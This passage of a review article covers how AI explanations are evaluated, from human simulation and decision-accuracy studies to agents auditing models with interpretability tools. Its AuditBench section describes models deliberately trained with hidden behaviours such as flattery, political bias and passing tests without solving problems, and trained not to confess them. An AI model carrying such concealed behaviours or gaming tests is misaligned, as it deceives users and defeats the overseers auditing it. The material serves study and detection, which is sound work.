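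The averages also obscure large differences between people. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, while many others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody predicted more than 15. So errors in the heatmaps mostly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI. Perfect fidelity wasn't enough for the rest, who still had to discover what to look for in the highlighted areas. When asked about the pattern, 23 people across the four groups described only the heatmap and didn't mention the curve.

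People who predicted accurately couldn't always name the rule. Of the 23 with high accuracy in the fully correct group, 12 named the right pattern, nine named a wrong one, such as the overall trend, and two named none. At 85% correctness, nine of the 17 people who named the right pattern scored below 80%. Some participants may have had trouble putting an abstract shape into words. Still, these results weaken the case for treating simulation accuracy as proof of understanding, because a person can apparently learn which shapes go with which answer without being able to state the rule.

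Participants' own ratings were a poor guide to how well they could predict the AI. They rated five statements, including that they understood how the AI worked and that the explanations were helpful. In the fully correct group, the ratings correlated with simulation accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43, but the correlations were near zero among people in that group who predicted fewer than 16 answers. In the other groups, the correlations were mostly near zero, and none was above 0.25. With about 50 people in each group, any single correlation could be off by nearly 0.3.

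In the group whose explanations were fully correct, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% and 55% correctness, 40% and 37% still agreed, although those groups could barely predict the AI. Users can't normally check whether an explanation is correct, and these results suggest that they can't rely on their own feeling of understanding to detect an incorrect one.

### False explanations that help

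Suppose a bank's model refuses every applicant from certain districts and accepts everyone else. Of 100 applicants, 40 live in those districts, and 36 of them have low incomes, compared with only four of the other 60. The explanation offered is that the model refuses people with low incomes. This is false, since the model doesn't use income. But a loan officer who relies on this explanation will predict 92 of the 100 decisions correctly. If she could predict only 70 without it, her gain is 22 points.

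Something similar happened in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, where one group saw heatmaps from a program that highlights the most eye-catching object in a photo without using any information about the classifier. The researchers estimate that people who saw only the label and the confidence would be right about 85% of the time on ordinary ImageNet photos. Heatmaps, including the unrelated ones, added roughly two to four percentage points. People who saw the unrelated heatmaps tended to reject more labels, which happened to help them when the classifier was wrong.

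A loan officer who only needs better decisions may not care that the explanation is false if her predictions are right 92% of the time. It becomes a problem when someone relies on it for another purpose. An auditor checking the bank for discrimination would conclude that the model uses income and miss that it uses districts, which may be a stand-in for race. A developer trying to fix the model would look in the wrong place. A scientist using a model to look for causes would plan experiments around a feature the model ignores. In medicine, as Shanklin and colleagues note, a doctor may want an explanation in order to check that a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence.

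The law sometimes requires true reasons. An American lender that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice with the principal reasons, which under the official interpretation of the rules must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin and colleagues say the notices are meant to discourage discrimination, by making lenders state their reasons, and to help applicants correct errors or improve their chances next time. In the example, a notice that gave low income as the reason would serve neither purpose. An applicant who found a better-paid job and applied again from the same address would get another refusal.

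The requirement doesn't specify how to find the reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed comparing the refused applicant with a reference applicant whom the model approves. Their method switches groups of features from one applicant's values to the other's in every possible order, averages how much each group changes the score, and names the groups with the largest averages. A different reference applicant could produce a different list. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the legal setting justifies some of the method's choices and leaves others open.

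### Is fidelity just another task?

Some researchers don't treat fidelity and gain as separate scores at all. The table of δ values in *TIP* includes Bastani and colleagues' diabetes tree. An ordinary decision tree had a fidelity of 0.85 to the random forest, and the extracted tree had 0.94. *TIP* counts the shortfall from 1 as error, so the error falls from 0.15 to 0.06 and δ is 0.4. (The table gives the receiver as a human, although no human took part in producing these two figures.)

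The calculation is legitimate because, if the task is to give the same answer as the forest, agreement with the forest is performance on the task. Infidelity can be treated the same way. It is the squared error of a receiver that takes the attribution's weights literally and uses them to predict how the model's score will change. A receiver without the weights might always predict no change, and its error would be E[(*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*))²]. Dividing infidelity by this error gives a δ.

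Fidelity to a model's outputs is a kind of task performance, measured for a receiver that takes everything in the explanation as true, never misreads it and has no other information. Real receivers ignore explanations, misunderstand them and add what they already know. These differences can explain why fidelity is high while the gain is zero, as it was for the people who stayed near chance with perfect heatmaps. They can also explain the reverse, since a useless heatmap may help a person by making her look at the photo more carefully.

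The argument doesn't cover fidelity to a model's internal process. Two models can give the same answer to every input and reach it by different calculations. An explanation that correctly describes one model's calculation would be false of the other's, but it would help a receiver predict both models equally well. A researcher could add tasks that involve changing the model's internal parts and predicting the result. Performance on those tasks would be better evidence about the process, though it is very different from what most users want from an explanation.

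Other researchers treat the gain as a form of fidelity. Hong and Roth write that simulatability can be seen as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor is a person or a language model. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) uses simulation accuracy as its faithfulness score. It tests each explanation on the behaviour that the explanation implies, so one that describes a few simple habits may get an easier test than one that describes a broad strategy. Poché and colleagues, by contrast, describe simulatability as a shift from internal faithfulness towards usefulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also treats simulation scores as an estimate of how useful an explanation would be to people.

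Mayne and colleagues call normalised simulatability gain a measure of faithfulness for a practical reason. Earlier tests planted a misleading hint in a question and checked whether the model mentioned using it, or looked for mistakes in the model's reasoning. Stronger models are misled by fewer hints and make fewer mistakes, so these tests detect fewer problems even if the explanations are no more faithful. Researchers can still measure a gain however capable the model is.

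Their principle is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model on related inputs. Even if this were always true, an explanation could help without being faithful, as the income explanation does. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that better predictions alone don't confirm that an explanation contains the model's true criteria. Their borrowed explanations, which produced most of the same gain, support this. The principle isn't always true in practice either, because Baer and colleagues' correct heatmaps left many people guessing.

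A simulation test can still expose a false explanation if it includes the right inputs. In the bank example, the income explanation and the true one imply different answers for only eight of the 100 applicants: the four with higher incomes in the refused districts and the four with low incomes elsewhere. An officer who trusted the income explanation would be wrong about all eight. A test of such applicants would show that the explanation is false, but to choose them, a researcher must already suspect that the model uses districts.

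## Explanations for people: decision accuracy and user satisfaction

When people make decisions with a model's help, most of the improvement usually comes from the model's advice. Explanations add much less, and in many experiments they add no detectable improvement, although users tend to rate explained advice more highly.

### Separating the explanation from the advice

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared people doing a task alone, with a model's advice, and with the advice and an explanation of it. The 102 participants looked at photos of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on the plate. The advice came from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time.

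| Condition | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 18 | 46% |
| With advice | 19 | 68% |
| With advice and explanation | 65 | 74% |

People did 28 points better with explained advice than alone, but advice without an explanation already improved their performance by 22 points. Only the comparison between the last two rows isolates the effect of the explanation, which is a gain of six points, or a δ of 0.81.

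Even those six points are uncertain, because the significance test seems to have treated all 2,016 answers in those two rows as independent. But they came from 84 people, only 19 of whom received no explanation. Buçinca and colleagues did obtain the same main findings when they repeated the experiment.

Some well-known studies don't test how people perform when they see a model's predictions without explanations. In one, five anaesthetists used records of past operations to predict which patients would run short of oxygen, and they did better with a model's warnings and explanations than with neither. As Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, the study didn't test the warnings alone, so it provides no evidence that the explanations helped.

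A researcher can also test the same person in all three conditions on the same question. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. Each person answered alone, again after seeing the model's choice, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Seeing the model's choice raised average accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, while confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, went from 3.66 to 3.61. Adding the explanation raised confidence to 3.81 but did not improve accuracy, which was 48.8%. This design may be slightly unfair to explanations, since someone who has just rejected the advice may not want to change their mind.

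### A partner of equal skill

The model's accuracy on its own is also a useful comparison. Bansal and colleagues reviewed earlier studies in which explanations had seemed to help and found that in every one, the model alone would have done better than the person and model together. In the apartment-price experiments, for example, people were off by an average of $331,000 on their own and $232,000 with a model, while the model alone was off by $200,000. As with the fake hotel reviews, people would have done better by copying the model more often.

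They therefore chose questions that people and the model answered about equally well. The model was right on 84% of the beer and book reviews, and on 65% of the logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance exam. They recruited 1,626 people and ended up with about 100 in each condition. On the reviews, people earned a bonus if they exceeded 90% accuracy, which they couldn't do by copying the model.

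The baseline group saw the model's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation of the model's preferred answer, explanations of its top two answers, or a version that added the second explanation only when the model was unsure. For the reviews, the explanations were words or phrases highlighted by either LIME or one of the researchers. For the LSAT, they were short written arguments based on a textbook.

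On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when they saw the model's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the model's preferred answer. People and the model together did better than either alone, but the explanation did not cause the improvement. No kind of explanation, including highlights chosen by a person, significantly improved on the baseline of showing only the answer and confidence in any of the three tasks. That baseline is hard to beat, but it is the right one for most developers, who can usually show a confidence score easily.

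### Two explanations of the same meal

Buçinca and colleagues also tested whether proxy tasks, which are easier substitutes for the real decision, would identify the right explanation. One of their two explanation designs showed four photos of meals that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. In a separate experiment, 183 people saw a meal, its true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide.

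| Measure | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Real decisions: preferred by | 37% | 63% |
| Real decisions: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real decisions: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

In the proxy task, there was no detectable difference in accuracy between the designs, even on cases where the AI's explanation was wrong (40% and 41%). In the real task, people caught many more of the AI's mistakes when they saw similar meals than when they saw the ingredient list. But they preferred the ingredient list, trusted it more and called it more helpful, so a developer who relied on their preference would have kept the design that was worse for catching errors.

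People who did the proxy task preferred the similar meals, which were the better choice. That was probably a coincidence, since they hadn't used the explanations to make any decisions about fat.

Buçinca and colleagues think the results differ because a proxy task forces people to study the explanation, while someone making a real decision may skip it if it takes effort to read. In a small follow-up that fits this idea, 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as most people in the proxy task had. Thinking aloud may have made them pay more attention to the explanations, but the sample is too small to establish much.

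### Over-reliance

Following a model's advice when it is wrong is called over-reliance. An explanation can encourage it while also encouraging people to follow good advice, and an overall accuracy figure combines the two effects. If the model is right on a share *p* of cases, and a person is right on a share *a* of those cases and a share *b* of the rest, then

accuracy = *p* · *a* + (1 − *p*) · *b*.

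The gain from an explanation is therefore *p* times the change in *a* plus (1 − *p*) times the change in *b*. For the meals, *p* was 0.75. Switching from the ingredient list to similar meals lowered *a* by 3 points and raised *b* by 15, for a net gain of only 1.5 points. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference in overall accuracy, even though the two designs had very different effects when the AI was wrong.

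Which design is better overall depends on how accurate the AI is. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, the ingredient list would be better once the AI was right more than 83% of the time. A hospital might still prefer the other design, since a doctor who follows a wrong diagnosis can do serious harm.

Bansal and colleagues found that for both beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the model's preferred answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, the explanations instead improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Most people could spot the model's mistakes about books unaided, which may have taught them to be suspicious of it.

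In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested 240 people on used-car prices, with a preregistered analysis. The model's advice combined separate assessments of each car's photos and specifications. Written explanations made people's decisions more accurate, but only by making them follow the advice more often, whether or not it was right. The advice was right on 75% of the cars, so following it more often improved accuracy even for people who couldn't tell good advice from bad. Participants who also saw the two separate assessments followed the advice more when the assessments agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was correct.

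The most encouraging recent result comes from Cohen and colleagues, who ran two further experiments with 20 people per condition, one on the visual puzzles and one on LSAT questions. They chose the items so that the model was right on six out of ten. The table includes some of the conditions. The overall figure for written explanations of the puzzles follows from the other two figures in its row.

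| Task and support | Correct when the model was right | Correct when it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: advice and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Puzzles: advice and language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| LSAT: advice only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT: advice and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT: advice and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

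On the puzzles, no form of support was significantly better than the advice alone. On the LSAT questions, the language model's explanations produced a gain of 24 points (δ = 0.53). People with advice alone did worse than the model, so they could have improved just by copying it. But copying can't account for the whole gain, because people with explanations did better than the model and corrected more of its mistakes.

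One plausible reason is that a reader can check a written argument about a logic question step by step, while a description of a visual pattern is harder to check. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people rely on advice more appropriately when they can verify it for themselves. Still, 20 people per condition is a small sample for such a large claim, and even with the best explanations people failed to correct more than half of the model's mistakes. (Cohen and colleagues also give identical test statistics for accuracy and for the correction of mistakes, which is probably a copying error.)

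Making explanations more persuasive doesn't seem to help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the model's prediction were more accurate than the model. The proportion was similar for people who also saw neutral explanations, and lower for those who saw persuasive ones.

Another approach is to stop giving advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed earlier experiments to test a procedure in which a person and a model judge each case separately and another person decides when they disagree. This was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons. It was less accurate in Lai and Tan's fake-review task, where the second person's decisions were little better than chance. Unlike explained advice, the procedure also needs a second person for every disagreement.

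### Fraud analysts at work

Most of these experiments used volunteers or online workers. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) instead used three professional fraud analysts, who review online purchases that a model can't confidently classify as genuine or fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the details of each purchase, then the details and the model's risk score, and finally an explanation of the score as well. The explanations came from three attribution methods (LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter), and each listed the six facts that had contributed most to the score.

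The analysts worked faster with the score but were apparently less accurate. Their accuracy fell from 62.0% with the purchase details alone to 51.0% with the score, then rose to between 56.5% and 59.7% when explanations were added. The explanations' apparent gain of 5 to 9 points over the score alone wasn't statistically significant, and they didn't improve accuracy over the purchase details alone. If these differences are real, the explanations mostly offset the loss of accuracy caused by the score.

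Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the study with the same analysts and made the task more like their real job. In the first study, the researchers had balanced the sample so that half of the purchases were fraudulent, but the real rate among reviewed purchases was about 15%. The analysts could now pass a case to a senior colleague, as they normally do. Each condition had 500 purchases. Two new conditions used fake explanations, one listing randomly chosen facts and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

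The researchers also changed the measure of success, because accuracy counts all mistakes equally and a shop loses more by letting a fraud through than by refusing a genuine customer. They counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the purchase price and a wrongly refused sale as a loss of 0.8 times the price. The 0.8 figure allows for some customers paying another way and others never coming back. The main score is the total loss as a percentage of what the shop could have earned with perfect decisions.

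| Shown to the analysts | Loss | Accuracy | Average time | Sure of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79 s | 12% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51 s | 24% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67 s | 27% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 66 s | 33% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 58 s | 36% |
| With random facts | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56 s | not printed |
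| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62 s | not printed |

None of the explanations significantly reduced the loss or improved accuracy compared with the score alone, and the real ones did no better than the fake ones. The explanations also slowed the analysts down. Practice can't explain this, because the explanations came after the score, so practice should have made the analysts faster.

The results for LIME show why the choice of measure matters. Analysts using it had the highest accuracy and also the highest loss, because they refused fewer genuine customers but caught less fraud. Approving every purchase would have missed all the fraud, yet it would have been about 85% accurate, which is better than the analysts managed in any condition.

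With only three analysts, this study can't show that explanations never help with fraud. It does show that the earlier result was fragile, because the same people, company and attribution methods produced a different pattern under more realistic conditions. In interviews, the analysts said the explanations drew their attention to parts of the data, but they wanted more context, such as how the highlighted facts related to their past decisions.

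### Counting effect sizes

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combines 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers. An effect size is one comparison on one measure, so a single experiment can produce several. Later accounts sometimes confuse effect sizes with experiments. For example, Guo and colleagues describe the work as a meta-analysis of 370 studies.

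The measure was Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), a difference of 6.4 percentage points if individual scores have a standard deviation of ten points. But people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to pay less attention to explanations.

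This is weaker evidence against explanations than it sounds, because the analysis compared effect sizes from conditions with explanations to those from conditions without them, and the two sets differed in their tasks, AI systems and participants. Mishra and colleagues cite another meta-analysis that more directly compared explained predictions with predictions alone, and it also found that explanations had no additional effect.

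A newer analysis of generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), seems to reach a different result. It used AI agents to find and read the studies, and its latest run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). This time, the improvement over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002).

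That doesn't show that the explanations caused the improvement. The comparison is again between different experiments, and the baseline is a person working alone, so the AI systems that gave explanations may have given better advice. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory and didn't correct for multiple comparisons. The result is a good reason to run more generative AI experiments that vary only the explanation, as Cohen and colleagues did with the LSAT questions.

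### What satisfaction ratings can show

The best-known questionnaire about explanations is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Robert Hoffman and colleagues published in 2018. After working with a system, users rate on a five-point scale how much they agree with short statements about its explanation. The statements cover whether the explanation is satisfying, sufficiently detailed, complete and useful for their goals, and whether it helps them understand how the system works, tells them how to use it and shows them how accurate it is.

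Only users can say whether an explanation satisfied them or had enough detail for them. But they can't tell whether it is complete without knowing what the model did, and they can easily be wrong about whether they understand the model. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, many people who had seen badly wrong heatmaps still said they understood the AI.

Explanations often raise people's ratings of an AI's help without improving their performance. In Bansal and colleagues' study, 57% of people found the AI's help with beer reviews useful when they saw only its answer and confidence, compared with 70% of those who also saw highlights chosen by a person. The corresponding figures were 49% and 65% for book reviews, and 45% and 63% for the LSAT, where the explanations were an expert's written arguments. The explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks.

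The fraud analysts' ratings weren't consistent between studies. In the first study they liked LIME least, but in the second they were most confident in their decisions and rated the available information most highly when they had LIME. The questionnaires asked about different things, which may explain the change, but a company could have reached opposite conclusions about LIME depending on which one it used.

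Ratings still carry some information. The analysts could tell that the fake explanations were bad and rated the information in those conditions much lower. In the first study, they were also less inclined to say that LIME helped them decide faster, and they were slowest with LIME. In Cohen and colleagues' LSAT experiment, the explanations rated highest for understanding, clarity and trust also helped most. Researchers have to measure both ratings and gains to find out whether they agree.

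The most legitimate use of a satisfaction score is to help predict whether people will use a tool at all. An explanation has no effect if nobody reads it. Suppose one explanation raises its readers' accuracy by four points but only 30% of users read it, while another raises accuracy by two points and 80% read it. If readers and non-readers are otherwise alike, the average gain across all users is 1.2 points for the first and 1.6 for the second. Before a tool is in use, low ratings are a useful sign that people may not use it. Once it is in use, records of how often people open the explanations are better evidence than a questionnaire.

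### Simulated users

Experiments with people are expensive, so researchers usually test only a few explanations and often choose them because they are popular. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* proposes a way to narrow the choice first. A researcher trains a program to predict the correct answers from exactly what a participant would see, including the explanation, then tests it on new questions of the same kind. If the program does no better with an explanation than without it, the explanation probably lacks the information people would need.

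The paper tested this on three tasks. One was to predict a model's output. Another was to say whether the output would rise if a particular feature increased. The third was to detect whether someone had damaged a model's training data by replacing missing ages with the average age. The figures for people come from Hase and Bansal's earlier study for the first task and from new experiments, with 20 people per condition, for the other two. (A GAM, or generalized additive model, is a readable model that adds up a separate effect for each feature.)

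| Task and explanation | Program | People |
|---|---|---|
| Predict output: LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| Predict output: Anchors (if-then rules) | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| Predict output: none | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Effect of an increase: LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| Effect of an increase: SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| Effect of an increase: GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| Effect of an increase: none | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Damaged data: SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
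| Damaged data: GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| Damaged data: LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Damaged data: model's output only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

When one explanation helped the program much more than another, it also helped people much more. The best explanation depended on the task in the same way for both. LIME was far better than SHAP for predicting the effect of an increase, and SHAP was far better for detecting damaged data. A researcher who could afford to test only two explanations with people would have chosen well by using the program's results.

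Small differences in the program's scores didn't carry over to people. On the second task, the program did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse. The program's scores were much higher than people's, so they don't show how large the gain will be for people. The program had up to 1,000 training examples, while people in the new experiments had 15 and could get tired or skip part of an explanation.

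The program can also score high because of leakage. In the first task, it was given LIME's explanation of the same input whose output it had to predict. Adding up LIME's weights approximates that output, so the program could get a perfect score with little more than arithmetic. Simulated users are therefore more reliable for ruling out explanations than for choosing the best one. Even ruling one out can be a mistake if the program is too simple to use an explanation that a person would understand.

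## Testing interpretability tools by what they add for an investigating agent

A language model can act as an agent that plans and carries out its own investigation, rather than answering set questions as simulated users do. Researchers let such an agent study a model with and without an interpretability tool. The tool's score is how much better the agent does with it, which papers on auditing call "uplift". Agents are convenient for these tests because, unlike people, they can start afresh hundreds of times.

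Many of the tools read activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a short list of features, each with a label describing what it seems to respond to. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder writes a free-form description of an activation.

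### Finding a planted behaviour

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or presenting fake solutions to impossible programming problems. They made four models for each behaviour, one for every combination of two training choices. They implanted the behaviour with either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing it, then trained the model not to confess, using either a milder method that only showed it good answers or a tougher one that also penalised confessions.

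The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer models now outperform. It could always chat with the model it was investigating and change its instructions, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), the agent listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model checked whether any was right. The researchers repeated this test 16 times for each combination of model and tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

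Three of the tools only query the model in unusual ways. With text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. With user sampling, it writes the user's next message. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's reply. Each also had an assisted version, in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success | Gain (points) |
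|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | |
| Text completion, assisted | 58.0% | 22.5 |
| User sampling, assisted | 53.2% | 17.7 |
| Prefilling, assisted | 51.6% | 16.1 |
| The same three, unassisted | 34.5% to 35.0% | −1.0 to −0.5 |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% | −4.6 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% | −13.2 |

The best tool has a δ of 0.65, and none of the top three needs access to the model's internals. But the comparison favours them because the tools' output didn't count towards the agent's 25,000 tokens. An agent with one of these tools saw many more of the model's answers for the same number of counted tokens, so some of the gain probably comes from more evidence.

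Text completion also worked especially well on the document-trained models, reaching 86.6% on those with the milder confession training and 82.6% on those with the tougher training. These models were trained on thousands of documents about their own behaviour, and continuing raw text is a natural way to bring that material back out. On the conversation-trained models with the tougher training, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

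Five tools worked on activations: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, two kinds of steering (adding a fixed pattern to the activations to push the model in some direction), and the logit lens, which shows which words the model would predict from a middle layer. On the document-trained models with the milder training, these tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on the equivalent conversation-trained models, and with the tougher training they lowered success by 3.5 points on one group and 3.8 on the other. Each group has 14 models, so the average gain across all four is about zero. Honesty steering accounts for much of this low average, as the other four tools raised success by about three points on average.

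### Good evidence that the agent doesn't use

Some tools produced informative output when the researchers tested them alone but didn't help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three reasons for it.

Agents might not use the tool they are given. In two thirds of the runs that offered unassisted text completion, the agent never called it. Agents that could prefill the model's response often started it with words the model would probably have generated anyway.

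A tool can also distract an agent from methods that would have worked. Agents that read the summaries of test conversations asked the model about a third as many questions of their own. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and agents followed these false leads.

Finally, an agent may see the right clue and not know how to interpret it. One model wrote programs that passed particular tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder showed agents a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but they kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

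When an agent does follow up a clue, the gain can be large. With chat alone, agents identified one model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, features about governance and regulation prompted them to ask about AI policy, and they succeeded in eight runs. They succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and 15 with assisted text completion.

Guo and colleagues found a similar shortfall in a much smaller audit. They trained two networks on online comments, one with toxic comments included and one without. Qwen3-14B simulated a user who saw a text and the most important sparse-autoencoder features, then judged whether the network had trained on toxic comments. The gain in accuracy was 0.00 with one or two features, 0.02 with three, 0.03 with four and 0.04 with five. According to the researchers' value-of-information estimates, however, a perfect reasoner could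 get about 96% of the possible gain from three features.

They conclude that the simulated user failed to extract most of the available information. That is plausible, but the perfect reasoner has an unfair advantage. There were only two networks, so it could use any consistent difference between them, including ones unrelated to toxicity. A sensible user who had never seen either network could not know what such a difference meant.

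### When asking the model is enough

A tool may seem to reveal a model's inner workings even when the agent could have learned as much by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder and design a test to control for it. They trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, choosing a film or breaking a safety policy. Each copy followed its own decision tree, which used between one and four of the ten facts in the prompt.

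A third of the models learned to give the true reason for each decision. Another third learned to give a false reason, based on facts that weren't in their rule, and the rest learned no explanations. The agent saw ten decisions, usually with one extra source of information about them, then wrote down a rule and predicted 90 more decisions. It couldn't choose which examples to see.

| Information besides the ten decisions | Models trained without explanations | Models giving true reasons | Models giving false reasons |
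|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model's explanation of itself was truthful, it was more useful than any tool. Otherwise, only the gradient-based methods helped, by about three to five points. Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input, and relevance patching is a refinement of the same idea. Each average has a margin of error of about two points, but every method was tested on the same models and examples, so the differences between methods are more certain than those margins imply.

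A better guess about the form of the rule can produce much larger gains than these. Zhong and colleagues also ran a simple program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten examples. Without access to the models' internals, it scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% on the three groups. Relevance patching was only 0.2 points better on the models that gave false reasons.

The agent still learned more from relevance patching than its accuracy suggests. For models trained without explanations, its score for naming the right facts rose from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100. The agent often knew which facts mattered, such as income, but not where the cutoff was. When rules used four facts, its accuracy was only 60.8% even with relevance patching, and 57.2% without it.

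Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on how much a tool can add. Let *D* be the ten examples, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new input and *Y* the model's answer to it. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

0 ≤ Acc\*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc\*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √( ½ · *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*) ).

The term *I* measures how much information the tool's output adds about the answer beyond the examples, explanation and new input. If it adds none, the best possible gain is zero. Guo and colleagues proved that a perfect reasoner gains nothing from an explanation computed from the input and prediction. A tool that reads the model's internals could still help such a reasoner, because ten decisions leave the model's rule uncertain and the tool could reduce this uncertainty.

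To find out why most tools didn't help, the researchers analysed the scores that tools gave to each fact in 80 of the car-buying models. Whether a fact was part of the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in scores from relevance patching, but 2% for the logit lens. Another 47% of the variation in the logit lens scores depended on which fact it was. The logit lens mostly showed what was in the prompt, which the agent could already read.

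An AI coding agent spent about 25 hours trying to improve the method. It tested 78 variants, including some with sparse-autoencoder features, but gained only one or two points over relevance patching and found no new kind of useful signal. Better prompting therefore seems unlikely to make the tools that failed here useful. However, the models were small and their rules were artificial. An agent that could choose its own examples might also do better, with or without tools.

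### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools help explain behaviour that arises naturally. An automated process called CHIVE produced their collection of odd behaviour, including the case in which Gemma misdescribed code because of its parameter names.

The process starts with thousands of prompts, about nine in ten of them from real conversations with chatbots. The model being explained answers each prompt 30 times. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags surprising behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question about the behaviour, such as whether the answer gives the wrong range, and another model uses it to count how often the behaviour occurs. The question's wording then stays fixed so that the counts are comparable.

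Claude next tries to find the cause by editing the prompt, usually 10 to 15 times, and collecting 30 new answers after each edit. In one case, Gemma had turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline. The story stayed a comedy when Claude changed the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" to "I love being accepted". A separate check removes investigations whose experiments don't support their conclusion. Each investigation costs about two dollars, not counting running the model being explained.

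These experiments provide the test questions. Each question includes a description of a behaviour and an edit, and the claim that the edit changes the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The researchers discard cases in between. The false claims are plausible because Claude had selected those edits as worth trying.

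The gap between 15 and 50 points reduces the effect of chance. With 30 answers before and after an edit, the standard error of the change can be as large as 13 points, so a measured change of 50 is almost certainly real. A measured change of 15 is less reliable, since the real change could be 30. The researchers therefore repeated the edits and dropped about 10% of the claims because their results didn't replicate. They also removed edits that changed several things at once, as well as behaviour with no clear cause, such as a story's heroine becoming Anna instead of Sarah after a trivial rewording. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

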